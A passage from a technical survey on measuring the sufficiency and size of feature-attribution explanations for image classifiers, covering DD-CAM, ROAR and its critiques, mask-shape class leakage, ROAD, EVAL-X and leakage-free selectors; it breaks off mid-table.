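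Dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so explanation sizes stay the same under a class test but can change under a threshold test. In a two-class problem, a difference of 2 between the logits gives the leading class a probability of 0.88. Dividing by a temperature of 2 reduces this to 0.73, so a subset that had passed a threshold of 0.8 now fails. ReCalX preserves the network's original decisions better than MCal does, but it doesn't correct misclassifications, such as a masked flatworm that the network classifies as a crossword puzzle.

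### Removing units inside the network

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) gives the network the complete photograph and switches off some of the units in a late layer, instead of masking pixels. In a convolutional network, a unit is a feature map, a small grid showing where the network has detected a certain pattern. In a ViT, it is a patch token. The aim is to find a minimal set of units that keeps the network's top class unchanged when all other units are set to zero.

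The search uses delta debugging, a method that programmers use to isolate the part of an input that crashes a program. It splits the units into two groups and sets each group to zero in turn. If the class stays the same, the method discards that group and starts again with the rest. If it can't discard either group, it makes the groups smaller. For example, if there are eight units and only units 2 and 4 matter, it first discards units 5 to 8, then unit 1, then unit 3. It stops when it cannot remove any single unit without changing the class.

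For networks whose last step adds up the contributions of the feature maps, such as ResNet-50, Khadka and colleagues test each map only once. The result does not always have the same guarantee, although they state that it does. Suppose three maps add 4, 3 and −5 to the lead of the predicted class over its only rival, so that the lead is 2. Removing the first map would make the lead −2, and removing the second would make it −1, so the search keeps both. It then discards the third and returns the first two, although either would now be enough alone. A second pass would discard one of them.

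Khadka and colleagues argue that zero is a natural value for an internal unit because it represents the absence of activation. This is most convincing for the last feature maps of a ResNet-50, where zero is the lowest possible value and means that the network did not find the pattern. The score of class c is

s_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck a_k,

where a_k is the average activation of map k, w_ck its weight and b_c a constant. A map at zero adds nothing to any class.

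This is the linear case from the section on constant fills, and it has the same weaknesses. The class that the constants b_c favour has an empty explanation, and a map that is equally active in almost every photograph can count as evidence. Zero also represents a silent unit rather than an unknown one. Single maps are often silent, but ordinary photographs probably never silence nearly all 2,048 maps at once, so that combination of zeros can be out of distribution.

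The claim is weaker for ViTs. Khadka and colleagues set patch tokens to zero before the last self-attention layer and say that this layer then operates only on the selected patches. But self-attention gives each token j a weight of exp(s_j)/Σ_i exp(s_i), where s_j is its relevance score, and this is never zero. If ten kept tokens have a score of 2 and 186 zeroed tokens have a score of 0, the zeroed tokens together receive 72% of the attention. They reduce the influence of the kept tokens and may add constant signals. Dropping the zeroed tokens would remove both effects.

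The ViT version also always keeps the class token, which the network uses to predict the class. By the last layer, this token already contains information from the whole image. A very small set of patch tokens might therefore preserve the predicted class because the class token already nearly determines it.

DD-CAM uses the original weights and gives the original answer when all units are active, but it explains only the last part of the computation. On chest X-rays, the heatmaps that Khadka and colleagues drew from the selected units scored 0.263 for overlap with regions marked by radiologists, compared with 0.181 for the best rival method, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On ImageNet, an explanation took between 1.5 and 1.9 seconds on average. They do not report how many units the minimal sets contained, and that count would not give a share of the image, because each unit can draw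 on a large part of it.

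## Retraining the classifier on masked images

Researchers can train a new network for each way of masking the images instead of correcting a frozen one. If the new network still recognises the classes, the remaining pixels must carry enough information to identify them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They designed it to compare attribution methods, but its results are also relevant to explanation size.

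### The ROAR procedure

ROAR tests a ranking of pixels in four steps:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average value of their colour channel. Hooker and colleagues used shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a network of the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
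4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat the training five times and take the average.

Removing the pixels that a good ranking places highest should lead to low accuracy, because those pixels matter most. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random.

When a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph were replaced, the frozen ResNet-50 classified only 0.5% of the test images correctly. Networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% for networks trained and tested on complete images. Lost information therefore accounts for at most 13 points of the frozen network's 76-point drop. The rest came from testing the network on a kind of image it had not been trained on.

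The 0.5% applies to pixels chosen at random. Searches by Chanchal and colleagues found subsets much smaller than a tenth of the image that preserved a frozen ResNet-50's prediction.

### The example with 16 features

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data for which they knew the informative features. Each input x has 16 features,

x = a·u/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and the label is "yes" when u > 0. The lists a and d contain 16 fixed numbers each, and a is zero in the last 12 positions, so only the first four features carry the signal u. All features share the noise η, which is much stronger than the signal, and each has a little noise ε of its own. The classifier is a linear model fitted by least squares.

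The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly lowered the accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the informative features began to be removed, after all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only the test with retraining showed that the ranking was wrong.

But the frozen model does use those 12 features. Its least-squares weight for feature j among them is proportional to −d_j(a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01), which is almost never zero. The 12 features contain no information about u, but they reveal η, and the model uses them to subtract the noise from the other four, so removing them makes its predictions worse. A retrained model loses little accuracy without them because it can cancel most of the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another.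 Both tests are correct, but the first measures how much the frozen model relies on the features, and the second measures how well a model can do without them.

Hooker and colleagues point out that ROAR also has a weakness with redundant features. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until the last of them is removed. A ranking that correctly puts one of them first then looks no better than one that starts with useless features. They suggest testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would reveal the redundant group. For models that don't use some of their inputs, such as a simple decision rule that uses only one of two equivalent features, they advise recomputing the ranking after each retraining.

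### Sufficiency for a model and for a dataset

A frozen classifier f can show which features are enough for f to keep its answer. A retrained one shows which features are enough for some classifier to predict the label. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) make the second idea precise in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. Let A be a rule that selects the positions to keep in each input, and M the set of all classifiers with a given architecture. In the notation used here, the predictive power of A is

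P(A) = sup_{g∈M} Pr[g(x_{A(x)}; z) = y],

where z is the fill, y is the true label and "sup" stands for the best result that any classifier g in M can achieve.

Retraining differs from the usual class test in three ways. The classifier g can be any member of M, the target is the true label instead of the answer f(x), and the result is averaged over a dataset instead of applying to a single input. If f mistakes a husky for a wolf, a sufficient subset for f explains the answer "wolf", while retraining measures how well the remaining pixels indicate the true label, "husky".

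Two redundant features are enough to show how the sizes can differ. Suppose a and b are both 1 when the label is "yes" and both 0 when it is "no", and the labels are equally common. The frozen classifier outputs "yes" only if a + b is at least 2, and removed features are filled with zeros.

- For a "yes" input, the frozen classifier needs both features, so the explanation has size 2. A classifier retrained on a alone is always right, so one feature is enough for the dataset.
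- For a "no" input, the fill alone already produces "no", so the frozen classifier's explanation has size 0. A classifier retrained with both features removed can only guess, so the dataset still requires one feature.

Retraining cannot increase the average size of sufficient explanations over a whole dataset, provided that the new classifier only has to match the old one's accuracy. If a masking rule preserves every answer of f, then f is as accurate on the masked inputs as on the complete ones. Since f is a member of M, the best retrained classifier must do at least as well. In the example, both averages are one feature. However, real training may not find the best classifier, so a measured accuracy is only a lower bound on P(A).

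Shah and colleagues justify retraining by arguing that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers. This argument is less convincing when one network learns from complete photographs and the other from scattered pixels, since the second must rely on whatever the masks leave. *GANMEX*, a 2020 paper on generated baselines, therefore treats ROAR more as a test of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

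Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether to explain the model or the data depends on the application, and illustrate this with credit scoring and biological discovery. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model used. A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease cares about the data, and may have no interest in the quirks of one model.

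### Keeping pixels instead of removing them

ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels, so it tests whether they are necessary. Hooker and colleagues also tested whether these pixels are sufficient, by keeping them and removing the rest, a method they called Keep and Retrain. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks retrained on either the top-ranked tenth of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph or the bottom-ranked tenth, which is what remains when ROAR removes 90%.

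| Ranking | Top tenth kept | Bottom tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% |
| Gradient | 67.63% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 53.38% | 10.41% |

The last two methods combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, either by averaging their squares or by taking their variance. They clearly did best under ROAR, because accuracy fell sharply when the 90% of pixels they ranked highest were removed. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the three simpler methods lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random.

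The ranking of methods is almost reversed for sufficiency. Keeping the top tenth of pixels from guided backpropagation gives the highest accuracy, while VarGrad's top tenth gives lower accuracy than a random tenth. A method can therefore be excellent at finding pixels whose removal lowers accuracy but poor at finding a small sufficient subset.

Oddly, the bottom tenth also beats a random tenth for the three simpler methods. The effect is stronger on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, where the networks reached 66.65% accuracy on complete images. With SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, they reached 65.36% on the top tenth and 64.54% on the bottom tenth, which share no pixels, compared with about 38% on a random tenth.

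Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Many attribution methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR keeps these pixels because they rank last, although they may be highly informative.

Removal can even make such pixels more informative. Suppose half of all crane photographs and a quarter of all heron photographs show a red crest, and the two birds are equally common. A crest is evidence for "crane" and against "heron", so ROAR deletes it from the cranes and leaves it on the herons. Before the removal, two thirds of the birds with a visible crest were cranes. Afterwards, all of them are herons, and the information the crest gives about the class rises from 0.05 to 0.14 bits. Cai and colleagues prove, using an approximation, that shared features become more informative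 in this way. Class leakage through the mask, which the next section covers, may also contribute.

One of Hooker and colleagues' results supports this account. When they squared the scores, so that pixels with strongly negative scores moved to the top of the ranking, the three simple methods did slightly better than random removal.

Hooker and colleagues concluded that Keep and Retrain distinguishes poorly between methods, because their accuracies lie much closer together than under ROAR. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), the extended version of the later paper, argues instead that ROAR's wide spread comes from comparing signed scores with squared ones. The ImageNet figures support this for the three simple methods, whose accuracies span 3.6 points under ROAR and 3.4 under Keep and Retrain.

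Cai and colleagues' own evidence for keeping pixels is weaker. On theoretical grounds, they expected integrated gradients to do best, and they treat its success on three small datasets as evidence for their tests. When integrated gradients then did hardly better than chance on a transformer trained on ImageNet, they blamed the method rather than the test. They may be right, but the results on the small datasets can't validate the tests if a failure of the same prediction doesn't count against them.

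### The bias towards blurry maps

Another criticism concerns the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let Z stand for the model and the attribution method, X for the image, A for the resulting attribution map, and Ã for the map after some further processing, such as blurring, that looks at nothing but the map. Then

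I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X),

where I(Z; A | X) measures how much the map reveals about the model and method once the image is known. If blurring a map improves its ROAR score, the improvement can't come from added information about the model.

They prove with a two-feature example that such improvements are possible. Both features are fair coin tosses, and the label equals the first. The model relies on the second feature half of the time, and the attribution map correctly reports which feature it relies on. ROAR removes the reported feature. When it removes the second, the first still reveals the label, so the score is poor. If a fixed map that always ranks the first feature highest replaces every map, ROAR always removes the first feature and gives the best possible score, although the fixed map contains no information about the model.

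The example depends on the difference between a model and a dataset. A model that relies on the second feature is a bad model, and a correct explanation of it fails ROAR because the feature is useless for predicting the label. A fixed map that always chose the second feature would also fail, so discarding information helps only when the result happens to match the data.

To see whether this matters in practice, Song and colleagues removed pixels from the bird photographs in the CUB-200 dataset without using a model. They either scattered the removed pixels at random or removed one random rectangle of the same area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

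| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A classifier retrained on images that keep only 10% of their pixels, scattered across the picture, is more accurate than one retrained on images with a rectangle hiding 30% of the picture. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that the scattered ones preserve a coarse version of the whole picture, whereas a rectangle can completely hide the object being classified, such as a bird. The explanation sizes measured by retraining therefore depend heavily on whether the method can select scattered pixels or only compact regions.

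Attribution maps show the same tendency. Song and colleagues smoothed the maps either with a slight Gaussian blur or by giving each pixel the highest score in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. They tested nine kinds of map on three datasets at three removal levels, for a total of 81 comparisons. The blur lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 comparisons, and the neighbourhood maximum did so in 74. Both also helped in most comparisons under ROAD, a variant of ROAR that uses a different fill. Many of the differences were small, and smoothing had no clear effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

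They also measured the total variation of the unprocessed maps, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar scores. In a straight-line fit, total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share removed. This fits Hooker and colleagues' observation that the two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed pixels spread across the image.

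Part of the improvement from blurring may be legitimate, though. The inequality limits the information in a map, but ROAR uses only the order of the pixels. A noisy map may contain the right information without its ranking reflecting it, and a little smoothing could correct the ranking. The experiment with rectangles avoids this ambiguity because its masks did not depend on any model.

### The geometric objection

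Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) criticise ROAR in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* for depending on the coordinates that describe the data. Suppose two images of different classes differ clearly in three pixels. A retrained network can distinguish them until all three are removed. If the coordinates were rotated so that the whole difference lay along one axis, removing that one coordinate would make the images indistinguishable. In the first case, ROAR also can't show which method ranked the three pixels in the right order, because accuracy doesn't fall until the last one is removed.

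GOAR subtracts a multiple of the attribution map from the image instead of deleting pixels. A diffusion model then makes the result look natural again, so that the retrained network can't learn to recognise traces of the subtraction. The score is the number of images that the retrained networks misclassify at one or more strengths of subtraction.

Park and colleagues first compared ROAR and GOAR on artificial data with 64 features. Each feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the correct attributions. ROAR gave the same result at every noise level, while GOAR gave worse scores to noisier attributions.

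This counts less against ROAR than it seems to, because all 64 features are equally informative. With the stated variance of 0.3, any one of them is enough to identify the class about 97% of the time. No order of removal is better than any other, so a test of rankings should find no difference between them.

A second, more convincing experiment used interpretable models, such as logistic regression, whose important features can be read off directly. On the Adult income data, the overlap between a method's top features and the true ones correlated at −0.75 with the accuracy drop in ROAR and at +0.97 with the drop in GOAR. On a credit dataset, the correlations were −0.63 and +0.95. Methods that identified the important features more accurately therefore tended to score worse under ROAR.

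GOAR cannot replace ROAR for measuring explanation size, because it changes every pixel a little and so leaves no set of kept features to count. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank individual pixels, and a sufficient subset is by definition a set of individual pixels.

### Fine-tuning and current advice

Retraining is still a common way to evaluate attribution methods, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) include it among the evaluation approaches in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone and recommend also reporting the total variation of the maps, but they do not discourage retraining.

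Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels and adapting the existing network instead of training a new one. They either fine-tune all of its weights or adjust only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Adjusting only the last layer also keeps the network closer to the model being explained.

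The results show how much a subset's measured sufficiency depends on this choice. In each case, the networks received the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest.

| Dataset | Original network, complete images | Trained afresh | All weights fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.04% | 98.99% | 98.95% | 96.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 83.86% | 69.99% | 31.57% |
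| STL-10 | 80.91% | 71.99% | 42.57% | 36.26% |

If sufficiency required 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, this tenth of the image would be sufficient for a new network but not for either adapted one. Shorter training may explain part of the gap, since fine-tuning used 20% of the training images and retraining only the last layer used 10%. On MNIST, the choice of network hardly matters, perhaps because a few strokes are enough to identify a digit.

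In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the network only once, on images with random pixels missing, so that no attribution method influences the training. They never remove more than a fixed share β of the input in training or testing, which keeps the test images similar to those the network has learned from. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also fine-tunes on masked inputs, but for text.

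Zheng and colleagues also derive explanation size from this test. If the attribution method is faithful, the score stays constant over certain ranges of mask size, and the lengths of these plateaus give the number of influential features. With β = 0.1, the network always receives at least 90% of the image, so the method does not test a small subset on its own. The inferred number is how many pixels influence the fine-tuned network, and those pixels might not be enough without the rest.

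## When the shape of the mask reveals the class

The classifier receives the shape of the mask along with the kept pixels. This shape can make a subset seem sufficient in two ways. A frozen classifier may respond to the mask's outline against the fill, for example by classifying an oval cut-out as a balloon. A classifier trained on masked images, as in ROAR, may learn to associate the positions of the kept pixels with certain classes, and can then predict the class without using their values, so the mask leaks class information. In both cases, the measured explanation can be smaller than its pixel values alone would justify.

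### Masks that change a frozen classifier's answer

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, built masks that support labels the classifier had rejected. For an image x and any label a, they search for the mask m that minimises

E[−log f(m·x + (1 − m)·x̄, a)] + λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ_TV·TV(m),

where x̄ is a random training image that serves as the fill. As before, ‖m‖₁ is the soft size of the mask and TV(m) its total variation, so the weight λ_TV controls how smooth the mask must be. To test a mask, they keep its top-ranked pixels, turn the others grey and average the label's probability over subsets of all sizes.

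For a small photograph from CIFAR-10, one network assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to "bird" and at most 0.00001 to "frog". A mask made for "frog" raised the average probability of "frog" to about 0.71. In a photograph of a ship, a mask made for "cat" raised "cat" to 0.18. All the visible pixels came from the original photographs, and the search included the smoothness penalty. If a search can find a subset of pixels for "frog" in a picture of a bird, finding one for "bird" is weak evidence that the classifier relied on those pixels.

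Gupta and colleagues therefore score a method on every label, using two measures named after terms from logic. Let f(a) be the probability of label a on the intact image and g(a) its average probability under the mask made for a. Completeness is g(a)/f(a) and soundness is f(a)/g(a), both capped at 1, with a small floor for tiny probabilities. Low soundness means that the mask makes a label more likely than it was on the intact image. For one photograph, a network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Masks made with a weak smoothness penalty raised the average probabilities to 0.70 and 0.29, so soundness for "desktop computer" was only about 0.45. A penalty ten times as strong gave 0.65 and 0.15, which raised that soundness to about 0.9 and hardly affected "desk".

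The table shows the effect of the penalty on CIFAR-10. Each score is the average over images of the worst score among the labels tested. The test with all ten labels used only subsets covering 20% to 60% of the image.

| Weight of the penalty | Completeness, two likeliest labels | Soundness, two likeliest labels | Completeness, all ten labels | Soundness, all ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
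| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

Smooth masks help a great deal against the runner-up label but much less against the full list of labels. In these tests, probabilities below 0.1 on the intact image counted as 0.1, so soundness could not fall below 0.10. A score of 0.10 means that in almost every image some wrong label reached a probability close to 1. Even the strongest penalty lowered that probability only to about one half. It also lowered completeness, so a search with smooth masks would probably need more pixels to reach the same threshold. The trade-off was better on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where increasing the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.01 raised soundness from 0.65 to 0.84 and lowered completeness by only 0.03.

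Gupta and colleagues attribute the problem to the positions of the grey pixels, but selectively hiding features can also cause it. Suppose a linear classifier answers "yes" when its score is above zero, and four features contribute 3, 2, −1 and −1 to that score. The full score is 3, so the answer is "yes". If the mask keeps only the last two features and the fill is zero, the score is −2 and the answer is "no". The answer changes because the mask hides the evidence for "yes", even though the mask doesn't form a misleading pattern.

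Restricting the mask's shape also helps here, provably so for linear classifiers. After the features are randomly shuffled, blocks of adjacent features that are long enough can support the right answer but almost never the wrong one. A block includes features regardless of the sign of their contributions, so its sum tends to have the same sign as the total. Decisions with a smaller margin need longer blocks.

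### A code made of positions

A classifier trained together with the explanation method can learn to infer the class from the positions of the pixels that the mask keeps. In L2X, a method from 2018, a selector network picks k pixels of each image, and a predictor network classifies the masked image. The choice of one pixel from the 784 in an MNIST image can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, more than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

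Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a digit and obtained 96.0% accuracy. The value of one pixel reveals very little about a digit. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the class in the position of the pixel it selected, which the predictor then decoded.

They also prove that this is the best solution under a common training objective, which rewards correct predictions and penalises every kept feature. If the input determines the class with certainty and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal explanation for each input has at most one feature, however much evidence the task requires. Larger subsets can encode far more information. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels out of 784, so the choice can encode about 41 bits, enough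 for both a class and a finely graded confidence.

A selector can also fail less conspicuously, by removing features that only determine which other features matter. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, imagine a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea in warmer weather. Temperature matters every day, but a mask that keeps the iced drinks already reveals that the day was warm, so the selector can drop the temperature and keep one fewer feature. On three artificial datasets of this type, Jethani and colleagues found that L2X kept the feature that determines which others matter for 24% to 62% of inputs, and INVASE, a similar method, kept it for 38% to 47%.

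### How much the mask adds

Most attribution methods have no selector that could learn a code. Their masks still depend on the image, however, and ROAR trains a new classifier on the results. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate what such a classifier can learn from the mask from what it can learn from the pixel values. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, including its fills. Then

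I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

- I(x′;C) is the information about the class in the masked image, in bits. It limits the accuracy that a retrained classifier can reach.
- I(C;x′|M) is what the masked image adds for someone who already knows the mask. Rong and colleagues call it the feature information and want the test to measure it.
- I(C;M) is what the mask reveals about the class without any pixel values.
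- I(C;M|x′) is what the mask would add for someone who already has the masked image. Its name is the mitigator, because it cancels the part of the mask's information that the image conceals.

The identity follows from calculating the joint information in x′ and M in two ways, once starting with the image and once with the mask.

In a task with two equally common classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right", a good attribution method marks the object and ROAR removes it. The position of the hole then reveals the class, so the mask contains one bit of information about the class. Whether the classifier receives this information depends on how the hole is filled.

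| Term | Grey fill | Seamless background fill |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Mask information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mitigator (subtracted) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Information in the masked image | 1 bit | 0 bits |

When removed pixels are filled with grey, the shape of the mask still reveals the class. A retrained classifier is therefore always right even though the object is gone, and ROAR gives a correct map the worst possible score. In a test of sufficiency, the same leak makes explanations too small. If a rule kept one background pixel on the object's side, a retrained classifier could identify the class from the pixel's position, whatever its colour.

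Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal by training a network on masks alone, without pixel values. The masks came from eight attribution methods applied to CIFAR-10. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. Another small network could identify the pixels with the constant fill almost perfectly, so the mitigator was close to zero and did not offset the leak. The leak may explain part of the odd result from Hooker and colleagues, in which the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels supported higher accuracy than a random tenth.

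The feature information is not a perfect target, though. In the left-or-right task, an explanation that keeps the object in its place and removes the background keeps the right evidence, but I(C;x′|M) is still zero because the mask already gives the answer. When values and positions carry the same information, the identity counts all of it as coming from the mask. The 80% figure therefore shows how much a classifier could learn from positions, not how much of its accuracy is undeserved.

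### Hiding the mask with a better fill

If nobody can tell which pixels are original, nobody can read the mask. Rong and colleagues therefore replaced the constant fill with noisy linear imputation, which gives each missing pixel a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = A/6 + B/12,

where A is the sum of the four direct neighbours and B the sum of the four diagonal ones. The eight weights add up to 1. If the four direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the four diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, their equations depend on one another, and the program solves them together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels by the exact formula.

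The new fill changed which attribution methods looked best. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of tests, where 1 means both tests rank the eight methods in the same order and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Tests compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same two orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
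| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the rankings any more. Their test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), runs the frozen classifier on images whose removed pixels have been filled in linearly. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

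Agreement between tests does not prove that the rankings are right, and ROAD does not stop the leak completely. The detector network made many more mistakes on the linear fill, but it still did better than it could have with a perfect fill. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a mask and an image that both depend on the class must share some information. The fill is least convincing for small subsets. With 5% of the pixels left, it spreads a few colours over the image in smooth patches, so the original texture probably stands out.

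Researchers now use ROAD alongside the older tests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, report ROAR, insertion and deletion, and add ROAD as a "leakage-aware" check. Their method ranked first on ROAD for three ImageNet classifiers. They describe the fill as a "fixed imputer". If that means a constant value, the check lacks the component that hides the mask.

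### Evaluators trained on random masks

Another remedy leaves the mask visible but keeps the evaluator from learning to infer the class from its shape. Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, EVAL-X, on inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to keep each feature, so the masks are unrelated to the class. In the ideal case, EVAL-X learns F(y | x_S), the true probability of each class given the values in any subset S. It can then test subsets chosen by any method.

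The table compares accuracy on MNIST under each method's own predictor and under EVAL-X. BASE-X is a control that trains its two networks jointly. REAL-X is the proposed remedy. Its predictor is trained only on random masks, and its selector is trained to find small subsets that this predictor classifies well.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
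| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy dropped from 75.0% to 54.0%, almost the level of guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

REAL-X's own predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective, yet they differ by seven points on the same subsets. The selector probably found subsets that suit its own predictor's quirks. A search can exploit weaknesses even in a network that has never learned a code, as the masks for "frog" and "cat" showed.

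Training on coin-toss masks also prepares the evaluator poorly for small subsets. These masks keep an average of 392 pixels of an MNIST image, with a standard deviation of 14, so the evaluator practically never trains on fewer than 300. A test with one pixel is therefore far out of distribution. The conclusion about L2X still holds, since no single pixel value can identify a digit 96% of the time, but the exact figure of 11.4% means little. To evaluate subsets of a few percent of the pixels, the evaluator would have to train on masks of that size as well.

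Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, apply the idea to existing ImageNet classifiers. They fine-tune a classifier on ordinary images, half of which have one random patch missing. Then they remove each patch in turn and check whether the attribution method gave the highest scores to the patches whose removal lowers the class score most. The masks are independent of the class in training and testing, so I(C;M) = 0. Fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.12% to 76.92% on complete images, and from 41.94% to 53.97% on images without the patch whose removal hurt most.

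This guarantee is exact, but it holds only if the mask is chosen without looking at the image, and a search for a sufficient subset uses the image to choose the mask. The test also removes only one patch out of at least 16, so the classifier always receives about 94% of the image or more. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test ignores combinations of patches and differences within a patch, and that fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour.

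### Leaving out the evidence against a class

A method that picks features to support a given class can mislead even a perfect evaluator. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes a hospital patient whose discharge notes imply a 55% chance of readmission. The notes record that the patient "denies chest pain". An explanation of "readmitted" that omits "denies" might raise the estimated chance to 80%. With a threshold of τ = 0.7, this explanation would pass a test that the complete notes fail.

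The effect can inflate scores over a whole dataset. If the explanation can depend on the true label y, the average of log F(y | x_S) can exceed the average of log F(y | x), so part of the input predicts the label better than all of it. This cannot happen if the explanation depends only on x. In that case, x alone determines the prediction q, and for a given x the average of log F(y | x) − log q(y) over the possible labels is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. When the mask changes with the label, q changes too, and this argument fails.

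Most explanations concern the predicted class, which does depend on x alone. They can't outperform the full input on average, but Jethani and colleagues prove that, for particular inputs, they can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. Searches such as SIS are vulnerable to this because they select features using only the probability of the class being explained, and nothing in that criterion favors keeping evidence against the class.

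The proposed remedy is to choose subsets for which the whole distribution F(y | x_S) stays close to F(y | x). For the hospital patient, an explanation would have to keep "denies" for the prediction to stay near 55%. Such explanations would often be larger than those that only have to pass a threshold, because they must also include the opposing evidence.

In experiments with heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes, many of the seven methods that explained the true label scored better on a subset of the features than on the full input. Errors in the evaluator could explain part of this excess. Two new methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, help test this because they can't leak the label on average. They beat the full input's score in only two cases, and only slightly, which suggests that most of the excess was leakage.

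The practical advantage was less clear when the older methods explained the predicted class. Methods that compare whole distributions did best on the heart recordings and the retinal photographs. On the discharge notes, LIME and one version of SHAP were slightly ahead, but the margins of error overlapped. Neither of the new methods directly searches for the best subset of each size. Someone who wants to know which parts of a molecule stop bacteria from growing may also reasonably ask for the evidence for a single class.

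### Selectors that cannot leak

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, define leakage without reference to any evaluator. A selector leaks the label if knowing that it chose S changes the probability of the label beyond what the values in S imply:

p(y | x_S) ≠ p(y | x_S, the selector chose S).

A selector leaks features if knowing that it chose S, in addition to knowing the values inside S, changes the probability of the hidden values. It has been proved that a selector leaks neither features nor the class exactly when the probability of choosing S depends only on the values inside S.

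Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the sum of the two. The selector follows the rule in the table.

| Input | What the selector keeps | Label | Probability of the label from the kept values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
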